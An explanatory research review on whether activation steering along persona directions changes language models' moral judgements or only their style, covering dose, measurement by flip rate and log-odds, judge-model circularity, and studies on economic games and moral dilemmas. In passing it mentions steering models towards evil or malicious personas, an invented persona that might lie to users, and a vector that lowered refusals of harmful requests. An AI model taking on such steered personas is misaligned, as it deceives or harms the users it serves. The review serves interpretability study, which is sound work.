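# Does steering a language model along a persona direction change its moral judgements or only its style?

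## What does steering along a persona direction do, and what can a changed answer mean?

Activation steering changes a large language model's behaviour while it runs. The model produces text one piece at a time, and for each piece it computes long lists of numbers, called activations. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to these activations without changing the prompt or the weights (the numbers the model acquired in training). Researchers have used it to make models more flattering, altruistic or malicious. When the added list represents a character or a character trait, it is called a persona direction.

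Steered models often give different answers to moral dilemmas, for several possible reasons. The model may now evaluate the options differently, or it may be answering as a character who would choose differently. Steering may also have changed only the model's wording, or it may have impaired the model. Most of the relevant experiments used open-weight models of roughly 7 to 120 billion parameters. Outsiders can edit these models' activations because anyone can download them. It is not yet known whether the results hold for the largest commercial systems.

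### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how a transformer processes text. The model splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. The vectors pass through a series of layers, and in each one, every token's vector takes in information from the tokens before it. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

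Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives, so a running sum builds up for each token from the bottom of the stack to the top. This sum is called the residual stream. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the vector for each token at each layer's output. Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the four models that Raj (2026) steered in *How Far Can You Steer?*, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token. Because all layers work on the same sum, whatever a researcher adds at layer 13 also enters the computation of every layer above it.

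### Why a trait might correspond to a direction

A list of 4,096 numbers also describes an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, with a direction and a length, or norm. Early work on word vectors found that these arrows can be added and subtracted meaningfully. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen", as if the step from male to female were the same arrow whichever word it starts from. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this. In the weak form Braun describes, networks encode some features approximately as directions, while in the strong form they encode all or nearly all features that way. Distance along a direction would then give the strength of the feature, so an enthusiastic review would lie further along the sentiment direction than a mildly favourable one.

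Good evidence supports the weak form. Simple linear classifiers find single directions that predict sentiment, truthfulness or refusal, and pushing the activations along those directions changes the corresponding behaviour. Some experiments count against the strong form because they found features arranged in shells or along curved surfaces, and Braun considers it almost certainly false for transformers.

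Steering needs only the weak form, but even under that form, directions for different concepts overlap. Braun cites a case in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests. A character trait is less well defined than sentiment, so there is little reason to expect its direction to overlap less with others.

### The persona-vector recipe

Chen and colleagues published the standard method for finding persona directions in 2025. It starts with a trait and a plain-language description of it. *Steering at the Source* (2026) summarises the method as using five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions that precede the conversation. One prompt in each pair induces the trait and the other suppresses it. The model then answers 20 questions under these prompts.

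Not every answer follows its instruction, so a second language model acts as judge. In the version that Moskvoretskii and colleagues use, the judge gives each answer a mark from 0 to 100 for expressing the intended persona and another for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that fall short of 50 on either. For each remaining answer they record the residual stream at a chosen layer and average it over all the tokens of the answer. They then average over all answers that show the trait, do the same for the answers that do not, and subtract:

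v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

The result v is the persona vector. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of v at the chosen layer while the model writes its answer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation the model computed, h′ is the activation it continues with, and α is a number the researcher sets. A positive α pushes towards the trait and a negative α away from it.

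Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, followed this recipe for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. They had another model write 50 moral dilemmas and put five altruistic and five non-altruistic prefixes before each, for 500 combinations. They steered at layer 20 of 28. One of their tests was the Dictator Game, in which the model receives $100 and decides how much to give a second player. Steering at α = 3 raised the average gift from $15 to $55. As α decreased from 0 to −2, gifts shrank slightly, but they grew again at more negative values, which suggests that selfishness is not simply the opposite of the altruism direction.

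The difficulty over moral judgements begins with the subtraction in the recipe. Both sets of answers respond to the same questions, so subtraction largely cancels what the questions contribute and keeps everything that differs consistently between the sets. Altruistic answers recommend different actions from selfish ones, but they also use different words. In Sun and Zhang's Dictator Game, the word "kind" appeared 0.02 times per answer without steering and 1.1 times at α = 3. The answers also came from a model that had just been instructed to behave in a certain way. Averaging cannot separate these differences, so a persona vector may combine a tone, a role and a way of ranking outcomes in unknown proportions.

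Raj uses contrastive activation addition, the older method the recipe builds on. It compares two opposed answers to the same question and records the activation at the position of the answer, not over a whole passage of free text. This leaves less room for differences in style, but the two answers can still differ in more than the trait the researcher had in mind.

### Dose

The value of α does not by itself determine how strong an intervention is. The added vector has the length |α|·‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the norm of v, and the same length can be a nudge to a large activation and a violent shove to a small one. Raj therefore reports the ratio

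η = |α|·‖v‖ / r

where r is the average norm of the unsteered activations at that layer. This ratio is the dose. A dose of 0.1 means that the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical activation.

*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of fear directions in a model that handles both images and text, reports average activation norms of about 244 to 391 at layers 22 to 24, and direction norms of 33 to 59. With α = 1, the push is therefore roughly a seventh of the activation norm. If one unit of α had instead stood for a full activation norm, the push would have been about seven times larger than any contrast in the data. The researchers expected a push that large to produce broken text rather than a graded change in behaviour.

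Norms also vary within a model. *Angular Steering* (2025) found that they rose steeply with depth in every model it examined, and that models of the same family followed different curves. In a 2-billion-parameter model, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found a norm of about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. A vector of length 15 would be a dose of 0.20 at layer 22 and 0.08 at layer 24.

Raw values of α from different studies are therefore not comparable. Sun and Zhang used values up to 5, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which extracted vectors for 53 traits, used values up to 2.5, but we can't tell from these numbers which study steered more strongly.

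This mistake can produce spurious findings. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered models towards concepts such as Paris. With a fixed raw coefficient, the effect appeared to grow with model size across the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, much like an emergent ability. But the norms of the directions and activations varied irregularly with model size, so the same raw coefficient produced an injection of between 0.12 and 0.27 times the activation norm. The apparent trend depended on the combination of raw units, the choice of measure, and a fixed layer and strength, and correcting any one of these removed it.

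Stating the dose as a fraction lets us compare the size of interventions, but not their effects. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 0.5 to bring out an evil persona in OLMo-3-7B and 0.3 for a humorous one. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) needed far smaller doses with another kind of direction, which they had trained to predict which of two tasks Gemma-3-27B prefers. They added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. Changing the dose from −0.06 to +0.06 raised the probability that the model chose the first task from about 0.01 to about 0.99. Wu and colleagues found that the effect rose with dose, peaked at low to intermediate values and then declined as the model's output deteriorated, so a result at a single dose doesn't show whether a larger dose would strengthen or weaken the effect.

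### One dilemma and four answers

The running example is a dilemma from *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026). A criminal gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader, which breaks the rule "Do not kill". The model must choose whether to kill him. Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models, and 19 leaned towards keeping the rule across the full set of dilemmas, so it is reasonable to imagine an unsteered model that refuses: "I would not kill the leader. Taking a life is wrong, even to save others."

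Suppose that a researcher adds a persona vector for a hardened mercenary. The replies that follow are invented. One possibility is:

> "No. I've put enough men in the ground and I'm not adding this one. He lives."

In a **style change**, the model answers in a new voice but makes the same choice (the option it selects, however it words the answer). A judge model that rates how much the answer sounds like a mercenary would give it a high score, but a count of choices would show no change.

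> "I kill him. That's the job, and I never lost sleep over a man like that."

Here the choice has changed, and the obvious explanation is that a mercenary would choose this way. A change in choices that happens because the model is answering as such a character is a **persona effect**. Gilg and colleagues describe language models as systems that produce text by simulating personas, with the helpful Assistant as the default. One known direction, the Assistant Axis, tracks how far a model has moved from that default. On this view, steering may simply replace one persona with another. A result from Moskvoretskii and colleagues makes this possibility worth taking seriously. They extracted an evil vector from a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant, using descriptions of a fictional person named Alex, and the vector still changed the finished assistant's answers.

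> "I would kill the leader. Refusing keeps my hands clean, but the hostages die for it, and their lives matter more than the rule."

This reply is in the model's ordinary voice, but the considerations carry different weights. If the choice changed because the model now weighs the options differently, that is an **evaluative effect**. Gilg and colleagues distinguish representing a thing descriptively, such as ice cream as cold, from representing it as favourable or unfavourable, such as ice cream as good. An evaluative effect requires a change in how favourably the model represents the outcomes. The model must still represent the killing as a killing and the hostages as in danger, but rank the outcomes differently. Only this would be a change of moral judgement in the full sense, meaning a change in an evaluation that shows up in the model's choices however the experimenter words or orders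 the question.

> "I refuse the leader the leader is hostages so save the leader. Option B. B. B."

A **degradation effect** is a change in choices that occurs because steering has impaired the model's reading, reasoning or answering. If a broken answer contains the letter B and option B is the killing, a scoring program that searches for the letter will record a decision to kill. Broken answers are not always this easy to spot. The judge gave one of Moskvoretskii and colleagues' steered outputs 90.9 out of 100 for evil and 18.8 for coherence, so a near-nonsensical answer can still get a high trait score. At extreme doses, Sun and Zhang saw answers whose stated reasoning did not match the final choice, and some that switched between English and Chinese.

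These definitions concern what caused the answer, and the text of an answer is only weak evidence of its cause. A model playing a mercenary could give the speech about the hostages' lives, and a model that had really come to weigh lives against rules in a new way could express it gruffly. The boundary between a persona effect and an evaluative effect is also less sharp than the invented replies suggest, because a model that plays a mercenary thoroughly may rank outcomes as a mercenary would for as long as the role lasts. In practice, the two effects differ in whether the new ranking depends on the role, and testing this takes further questions and interventions rather than a closer reading of the transcript.

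A single experiment can contain all four kinds of change. Suppose the unsteered model breaks the rule in 20 of 100 dilemmas of this type and the steered model does so in 40. Of the 20 additional violations, ten might be spoken in character, four might reflect a real reweighing, and six might be garbled replies that the scoring program counted as violations. Most of the other 80 answers might have changed in tone only. The measured rate of rule-breaking would still have doubled if all 20 additional violations had been garbled. The proportions can also shift with steering strength, since incoherent answers become more common at the extremes. Two laboratories using the same vector at different strengths could therefore report the same change in choices for different reasons.

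### Setting values and measuring them

The difference matters to people who steer models to give them certain values. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) points to demand for models that users can steer to an ethical perspective of their choice, and to evidence that a model's moral advice shifts readers' judgements. If steering changes only style, those readers get the same advice as before in a voice that suggests a different outlook. A persona effect does change the advice, but the new advice depends on the model staying in character, and the character may have habits that nobody requested. For example, a model playing a mercenary who is willing to kill a gang leader may also lie to the user.

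Researchers who use steering to find out what a model values risk drawing the wrong conclusion. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered 14 models along vectors for five basic moral concerns. The models' answers to a standard psychological questionnaire moved approximately in proportion to the dose, and the paper presents this as causal control of moral behaviour. Damage to the models is an unlikely explanation, because the response was so regular and general ability held up over that range of doses. However, the result could still be either a persona effect or an evaluative effect, because a model that had merely taken on the role of a person with those concerns would fill in the questionnaire in much the same way. The vector's name cannot settle the question, because the researcher chose it when deciding which contrast to build, before extracting anything.

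## How can a moral choice be measured apart from its wording?

Researchers have to infer a language model's choice from the text it produces. This can be difficult even in the gang-leader dilemma, which has only two options, because a model may pick whichever option comes first or answer "yes" to whatever the question proposes. Steering can strengthen or weaken such habits without changing how the model weighs the leader's life against the hostages' lives. A usable measure has to separate these habits from the moral choice and detect when the model has stopped responding to the dilemma.

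### From text to a choice

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced measures that later studies use. Its survey, MoralChoice, gave 28 language models 687 scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 without one. Sauter and Schirmer later took their dilemmas from MoralChoice.

Many different answers can express the same choice. If option B is to spare the leader, then "B", "I refuse to kill the leader" and "He lives" all select it. Scherrer and colleagues therefore define the action likelihood as the total probability of all the answers that express an action:

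p(a | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over every answer s that expresses action a

In this formula, x is the question. Nobody can list every possible answer, and some companies do not release their models' token probabilities, so researchers estimate the sum by sampling. They ask the same question several times, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and count how often each action comes up. Scherrer and colleagues took ten answers per question form for the ambiguous scenarios and five for the obvious ones.

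An answer's style can also affect how the researcher classifies it. Scherrer and colleagues' program looked for an exact match with a permitted answer, then for a common variation, and then for a match between word stems. These rules work when a model follows an instruction to reply only with a letter. They would miss a mercenary's "He lives", and they could count a broken answer ending in "Option B. B. B." as a choice. Sauter and Schirmer used a second language model to classify the answers that their rules could not resolve. They sorted every answer into one of four categories: the first action, the second action, a refusal, or an invalid answer.

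If the classifier makes more mistakes on answers written in character than on plain ones, the measured change in choices will partly reflect those mistakes. The simplest safeguard is to have a person check a sample of answers from both conditions without knowing which answers came from the steered model.

### Averaging over question forms

Scherrer and colleagues wrote three templates for each scenario. One labels the options and asks for A or B, one asks the model to repeat its preferred option word for word, and one asks whether it prefers one action over the other, yes or no. Each template appears with the options in both orders, which gives six question forms. The marginal action likelihood is the average over them:

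p(a | Z(x)) = Σ p(a | z(x)) · p(z), summed over every question form z in the set Z

The weight p(z) is how much each form counts. Scherrer and colleagues weighted all forms equally, but they point out that the analyst chooses the weights and that different choices can lead to different conclusions. Each ambiguous dilemma requires 60 answers, ten per form.

The yes-or-no template shows why both orders are necessary. Suppose steering makes a model more agreeable without changing its view of killing. Asked whether it prefers killing the leader over sparing him, the model says "yes" more often, so its measured likelihood of killing rises. When the actions are swapped, the extra "yes" answers count as sparing him. The two changes cancel in the average, but if only one order were used, the added agreeableness would look like a moral shift.

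### What the average hides

Averaging over both option orders cancels a model's preference for a label, but it also hides that preference. A model that answers "A" 80% of the time, whichever action has that label, chooses killing with probability 0.8 when killing is option A and 0.2 when it is option B. Its average is 0.5, the same as that of a model that is undecided in both orders. The table compares these two cases with a model that has a settled preference.

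| Model's behaviour | Killing is option A | Killing is option B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually spares the leader | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Says "A" 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Always says "A" | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Suppose a model starts in the top row and steering damages it so badly that it always answers "A". Its marginal action likelihood for killing rises from 0.1 to 0.5. If a study reports only that average, it looks like a large shift towards breaking the rule, although the model now ignores the options. The study therefore has to report the result for each order alongside the average.

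Scherrer and colleagues also calculate a consistency score, which compares the model's answers under each form with its average answer:

consistency = 1 − (1/|Z|) · Σ KL(p_z ‖ p̄)

Here |Z| is the number of forms, p_z is the distribution of choices under form z, p̄ is the average distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The score showed that three small OpenAI models of the time answered confidently but contradicted themselves when the order or the template changed, which had made them look uncertain even in the obvious scenarios.

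A summary score can still be too lenient. Scherrer and colleagues set their consistency threshold at 0.6. With logarithms to base 2, the model that answers "A" 80% of the time scores 0.72 and passes. It would fail only if it answered "A" more than about 85% of the time.

### Flip rate

Averages of probabilities do not show how many decisions changed. The flip rate does, and Sauter and Schirmer define it as the share of dilemmas in which the model's more probable action changes:

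flip rate = (dilemmas whose preferred action changes) / (all dilemmas)

They used the flip rate to study changes in a dilemma's context, but it works equally well for comparing a steered model with an unsteered one. With two actions, a flip means that the marginal action likelihood crosses 0.5, so a move from 0.48 to 0.52 counts but a move from 0.05 to 0.45 does not. The flip rate also counts flips in both directions alike. If steering turns ten dilemmas in a hundred towards killing and ten away from it, the flip rate is 20%, though the average likelihood may not change.

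Some flips are noise. With 60 answers, an estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the dilemma can flip when the researcher repeats the experiment unchanged. Sauter and Schirmer therefore report the boundary mass, the share of dilemmas whose unsteered likelihood lies within a small distance of 0.5. If a model has a high boundary mass, many of its flips may reflect instability. Running the unsteered model twice gives a direct estimate of how many flips to expect by chance.

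### Log-odds

Where a researcher can read the model's internal scores, sampling is unnecessary. Just before choosing a token, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. In *Echoes of Deeds* (2026), each prompt offers a morally positive, a neutral and a negative action under three labels. The researchers turn the logits of the labels into probabilities that add up to 1, and rotate the labels so that each action appears under different ones. They then calculate the log-odds of the positive action:

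log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

With only two labels, the log-odds are the difference between the labels' logits. They are zero at 50% and have no upper or lower limit, so they can change substantially near 0% and 100%, where the probability barely changes.

Suppose that steering raises the probability of killing the leader from 2% to 5%. The log-odds rise from −3.89 to −2.94, a change of about 0.95, which would be enough to raise a probability of 50% to 72%. But the model would choose to kill the leader in only about two more answers out of 60. Reporting only log-odds can make this look like a large moral shift, while sampling 60 answers per dilemma may miss it altogether. Log-odds are better evidence that the vector affects the comparison between the options at all, while probabilities show how often a user would encounter each choice.

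Log-odds also make it easy to separate preference from position. Let L₁ be the log-odds of killing when killing is option A, and L₂ the log-odds when it is option B. If the attraction of the letter A adds a fixed amount in one order and subtracts it in the other, then

preference = (L₁ + L₂) / 2, and pull of the letter = (L₁ − L₂) / 2

For the model that says "A" 80% of the time, L₁ is 1.39 and L₂ is −1.39, so the preference is 0 and the pull of the letter is 1.39. If steering changes only the pull of the letter, it has not changed the choice.

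This method ignores any probability the model gives to answers other than the labels. A model might give 1.2% of its probability to A, 0.8% to B and the remaining 98% to the opening words of a refusal. If the two labels are normalised to sum to 100%, the model appears to prefer A by 60 to 40. Steering could change that to 80 to 20 while the model still refused nearly every time. Log-odds are therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the total probability on the labels.

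### Refusals and invalid answers

Scherrer and colleagues wanted a choice in every scenario, so they instructed the models not to start with phrases such as "I cannot". They excluded invalid answers from the calculation. If a model gave no valid answer to a template, they set the likelihood for that template to 0.5, as did Sauter and Schirmer.

Scoring a refusal as 0.5 has little effect when refusals are rare. Most of the models Sauter and Schirmer tested refused or gave invalid answers less than 5% of the time, although Llama 2 7B Chat did so far more often. But those models were unsteered, and steering can change the refusal rate. Suppose a model's likelihood of killing is 0.1 under each of three templates. If steering makes it refuse to answer one of them, its average rises to (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.23. If it refuses all three, the average rises to 0.5. In both cases the model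 appears more willing to kill, even though it has become more cautious.

Excluding refusals can distort the result in another way. If a steered model refuses nine times out of ten and chooses to kill once, its likelihood of killing is 1.0, based on a single answer. A paper avoids both problems by first reporting the shares of all four outcomes (the two actions, refusals and invalid answers) before and after steering, and only then calculating the likelihood.

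### Reversing the emphasis

Swapping the options doesn't change how the dilemma is described, so a harder test is to describe the same conflict from the other side. Researchers tried this on the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 in an informal project that began at a hackathon. They steered with individual features, which are directions that an interpretability tool had identified and labelled automatically, rather than with persona directions produced by the standard recipe. The models rated moral statements on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

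Some of the statements concerned instrumental harm, meaning harm to one person for the sake of others. One example was that it is permissible to manipulate and publicly humiliate someone to stop him from harming countless innocent people. Llama tended to disagree with these statements, and steering hardly changed Llama 3.3's answers. This could mean that the newer model has a firm principle against using people.

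The researchers then inverted each statement. The example now called it morally necessary to risk the harm to the innocents rather than manipulate and humiliate the man. They reversed the scoring too, so that agreement with the inverted statement counted as disagreement with the original. A consistent respondent would have received about the same score both times, because if humiliating the man is permissible, refraining cannot be necessary. But Llama tended to disagree with both versions, so most of its scores moved from low to high acceptance of instrumental harm.

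The researchers also tried steering with 59 features at strengths from −0.5 to +0.5 and recorded the largest change each feature produced in each answer. Llama 3.3 was largely resistant on the original statements and noticeably less so on the inverted ones, so its apparent firmness was partly a response to the phrasing. Resistance to steering on one wording is therefore weak evidence of a settled judgement. The experiment does not show what Llama's view of instrumental harm is, because it relied on single-token answers and measured the size of the largest change but not its direction. For the gang-leader dilemma, the equivalent test would be to ask both whether the model may kill the leader and whether it must let the hostages die.

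### Attention items and reversed scales

Psychologists face a similar problem with people who tick boxes without reading. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, which respondents answer on a scale from 1 to 6. To catch inattentive respondents, it also includes two items with an expected answer, one low and the other high. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) applied this check to six open-weight models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which they compared with 1,282 Norwegians.

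The researchers first asked the models for a number. The two Norwegian-specialised NorMistral models wrote prose instead, and Qwen2.5-1.5B mostly repeated a single digit. The researchers then read the probabilities of the digits 1 to 6 at the first answer token and used them to calculate the average digit. This always produces a score, even for a model that would never have written a digit. NorMistral-7B almost always favoured "1" until the researchers ended the prompt with the Norwegian word for "Answer:".

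Passing the attention check required a score of 3 or lower on one control item and 4 or higher on the other. Under this rule, 92.2% of the human respondents passed, and Andersen and Dichas required a model to have at least that probability of passing. Someone answering at random would pass 25% of the time. Gemma 4-E4B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B passed, while both NorMistral models and Qwen2.5-1.5B failed. The models that failed gave answers clustered around the middle of the scale regardless of the item. This put their average scores close to the human ones on all five foundations, so without the control items they would have looked the most human of the six.

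The researchers then reversed the scale, so that 1, rather than 6, meant the strongest agreement. Qwen3-8B's probability of passing fell from 99% to about 30%, which suggests that it had been responding to the digits' position rather than their meaning. When a system prompt described the model as an ordinary Norwegian survey respondent, its probability of passing on the reversed scale rose to about 98%. The persona changed whether the model read the scale correctly, so comparing moral profiles with and without a persona would mix changes in how the model reads the scale with any changes in attitude.

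Even the two models that passed in both scale directions gave a different profile in each. Andersen and Dichas measured the squared distance between each model's profile and the human average, scaled by how much people differ from one another. For Gemma it was 5.42 with the normal scale and 2.80 with the reversed one. With the two directions averaged, the persona prompt lowered Gemma's distance from 3.65 to 2.05, a smaller change than reversing the scale caused.

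Activation steering did much worse than the prompt. Andersen and Dichas built each vector from a single pair of opposed sentences, for example about loyalty and betrayal, and added it at layer 15 with α = 5. In both Qwen3 models, the loyalty vector nearly erased the differences between the five foundations, leaving their scores within 0.13 points of one another on a scale from 6 to 36. In Gemma, the vector raised loyalty by 5.7 points, but it also raised authority by 8.4 and purity by 5.9. Reversing the vector raised loyalty by 1.0 when it should have lowered it.

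The reversed vector, which pushes towards betrayal, also reduced Gemma's distance from the Norwegian average from 5.42 to 1.87. The distance shrank because Gemma's very high scores for care and fairness fell by about five points each while the other three rose slightly, which flattened the profile. A smaller distance does not by itself show that Gemma's moral judgements became more like those of Norwegians.

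We can conclude little about activation steering in general from these results. A vector computed from one pair of sentences also captures every other difference between them, and Andersen and Dichas chose α in a trial on NorMistral-7B, a model that had failed the attention check. They also did not repeat the steered runs with the reversed scale. Finally, a questionnaire measures attitudes rather than choices. Scherrer and colleagues preferred concrete scenarios partly because it is uncertain whether answers to such questionnaires reflect what a model would choose in a specific case.

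### Ratings by a judge model

Many steering studies ask another language model to judge how strongly an answer expresses the intended trait. A high rating confirms that steering changed the text as intended, but it does not measure the moral choice. To record the choice, researchers could separately ask the same judge which option the answer selects.

The persona-vector method uses a judge to select the answers from which the researcher calculates the vector. If the same judge, with the same description of the trait, later rates the steered answers, a high score mainly shows that the vector reproduces what the judge had already accepted as the trait.

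In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models reason about moral questions in four steps, and a judge model estimated how much each step drew on five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism. They used these estimates to score how consistently a model kept to one theory. The score correlated at 0.961 with the judge's own rating of coherence. But the judge had seen the theory labels for each step and had been told to give high marks for keeping to one theory and low marks for switching. Human raters who did not see the labels gave the consistent and inconsistent reasoning almost the same marks, about 81 out of 100. Huang and colleagues therefore do not count the correlation as independent validation. The human result does not settle the matter either, because they think their rating form may have been too crude to show a difference.

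### Reading a probe after steering

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict something from a model's activations, such as which ethical theory a reasoning step uses. It seems to offer a way past wording altogether, because it reads the model's internal state. After steering, however, its reading is partly built in. A linear probe calculates a score w·h + b, where h is the activation and w and b are numbers learned in training. If the researcher adds αv to the activation and reads the probe at the same layer, the score becomes

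w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + α(w·v)

The change, α(w·v), is the same for every dilemma, and anyone can calculate it without running the model. If the probe and the steering vector come from similar contrasts, w·v will usually be positive, and the probe's score for the trait will rise whatever the model goes on to write. Reading the probe at a higher layer is more informative, because the reading then includes the effect of steering on the layers in between. But the residual stream also carries the added vector up to that layer, so some of the circularity remains.

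Huang and colleagues ran both kinds of test separately. They built a vector from the difference between reasoning that kept to one theory and reasoning that switched theories. In the first test, they added this vector to stored activations and read the probe at the same layer, without running the model any further. Switching appeared to fall by up to 6.7% in Llama-3.3-70B and 8.9% in Qwen2.5-72B. They treat these figures as upper bounds and base no causal claim on them.

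In the other test, the researchers added the vector while the models wrote their answers. Without steering, both models were slightly more accurate on the benchmark questions when their reasoning kept to one theory. Steering widened this advantage from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen but turned Llama's advantage of 1.3 points into a deficit of 0.2. Compression may account for some of these changes, because only the steered models ran in a compressed 4-bit version.

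## When a model is steered, do its decisions move with its language?

Three studies from 2026 recorded steered models' decisions separately from the wording of their answers, and steering changed the decisions in all three. Sun and Zhang had a model divide money in economic games, Sauter and Schirmer asked for a choice between two actions in moral dilemmas, and Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, collected yes-or-no answers to everyday dilemmas in which honesty competes with other values. In the economic games, the model also had to justify itself, and its wording and decisions sometimes moved by very different amounts or in opposite directions.

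### Generous words and generous offers

Sun and Zhang used six games, including the Dictator Game, in which altruism steering raised the average gift from $15 to $55. In the Ultimatum Game, the second player can reject the model's offer, leaving both with nothing. In the Apology Game, the model has cost the second player $100 and decides how much compensation to pay. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how altruistic each answer was from 0 to 100 and separately extracted the decision, such as the number of dollars.

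In the Dictator Game, the model used less of the vocabulary of self-interest as its gifts rose. The word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer at α = −3, 0.2 times without steering and 0.02 times at α = 3. A pure style change would have left the gifts at $15, so the vector changed more than the tone.

The Apology Game shows that a rating can overstate how much a decision changes. Between α = 0 and α = 5, the altruism rating tripled while the amount offered rose by only half. The two scales have no common unit, so we can't put a single number on the overstatement. An offer that starts fairly high also has less room to grow, and α = 5 is outside the range Sun and Zhang focus on, −3 to 3, beyond which answers became less coherent. Still, judging by the ratings alone, we would have expected a much larger change in payments.

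In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the model can only cooperate or defect, the rating rose fastest. But the judge treated defection itself as unaltruistic, so the rating mostly tracked how often the model cooperated and added little to a simple count of those choices.

Strong steering away from altruism produced another mismatch. The rise in gifts below α = −2 also occurred in the Ultimatum Game but was less clear in the ratings. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the simple opposite of altruism. Another possible explanation is that any large enough push disrupts the model's habit of offering little and moves its answers towards a conventional figure, such as an even split. Sun and Zhang could have tested this with a random vector of the same size, but they ran none. By contrast, *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* included ten random vectors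 as controls.

Another comparison in the study is some evidence that the altruism vector contains more than friendly vocabulary. Sun and Zhang built a second vector in the same way for expecting *other people* to be altruistic, and rewrote the games so that the model predicted how much the second player would give it. The expectation vector moved these predictions further than the altruism vector did, and more consistently in the intended direction. If both vectors carried only a warm tone, they should have had similar effects. The difference suggests that the altruism vector represents something about the model's own conduct, although the model could be either playing a generous character or valuing the other player's money more highly.

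### Forgiving words and unforgiving choices

Sun and Zhang then repeated the procedure for forgiveness, which they described as giving second chances and restoring broken trust. They used eight situations from five games and kept α between −3 and 3. In the Trust Game, the model has $100 and can send some of it to a second player. The amount triples on the way, and the second player decides how much to send back. In the forgiveness version, this player has previously kept everything.

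Positive steering raised the forgiveness ratings in every game. In the Trust Game, however, the model sent less money as α increased. It also made less forgiving choices in a game about choosing a partner and in one where it could pay $5 to take $15 from a player who had taken more than his share of a common pool.

The answers in the Trust Game help to explain this. Without steering, the model usually expressed sympathy for the other player's difficulties and pointed out how much it could gain by investing. At high α, it wrote about rebuilding confidence step by step and proposed sending around $30 as a cautious sign of trust. The judge rated this language as highly forgiving. The vector may have made the earlier betrayal more prominent, since the texts used to create it were all about wrongs and how to respond to them, and writing about repairing trust also involves writing about the fact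 that it was broken.

The amount sent may also reflect more than forgiveness, because the money triples and sending it is partly an investment. A person can forgive a debtor and still lend him less next time. Some of the apparent contradiction may therefore come from mistaking caution for resentment. This explanation works less well for the punishment game, where the model gains no money by paying $5 to hurt the other player.

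These results come from a single model, Qwen 2.5-7B. The judge that rated the answers had also selected the answers Sun and Zhang used to calculate the vectors, so a bias common to both steps could have raised the forgiveness ratings. That bias could not as easily explain why the payments moved the other way.

### A choice with little room for style

Sauter and Schirmer kept the fixed answer formats of the MoralChoice survey, so steering can change hardly any wording. Their dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, contains 302 of the survey's dilemmas, with up to three variations of each. GPT-4o wrote the variations, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

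Each variation adds a consideration in favour of breaking the rule while keeping the two actions the same. In the gang-leader dilemma, a consequentialist variation could state that killing the leader would prevent greater loss of life. An emotional one could describe the hostages' terrified screams, and a relational one could make the hostages the model's family. The contextual preference shift measures the effect:

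CPS = p(breaking the rule | dilemma with added context) − p(breaking the rule | original dilemma)

Both probabilities are marginal action likelihoods. A CPS of 0.10 means the added context made the model 10 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

Although 19 of the 22 models leaned towards keeping the rule in the original dilemmas, nearly all of them became more willing to break it when the context changed. Most shifts were between 5 and 15 points. For dilemmas about killing, the average shift was 10.1 points with consequentialist context, 4.7 with emotional context and 4.1 with relational context. Models that kept the rule more often at baseline shifted about as much as the others. Some models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, initially had few borderline preferences but still reversed many of their decisions, so random variation is an unlikely explanation.

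Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People responded most to relationships (12.2 points), then to emotion (10.5), and least to consequences (8.3), whereas the models on average responded most to consequences.

These shifts are a useful comparison for steering because they show how far an added reason moves a model's choices. Sauter and Schirmer tried to produce the same shift without the reason in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They recorded the activation at the last token of each dilemma with and without the added context and subtracted one from the other. They then averaged the differences over 106 dilemmas, giving more weight to those in which the context had made rule-breaking more likely and none to those in which it had not. The resulting direction contrasts two situations rather than two characters, so it is not a persona direction.

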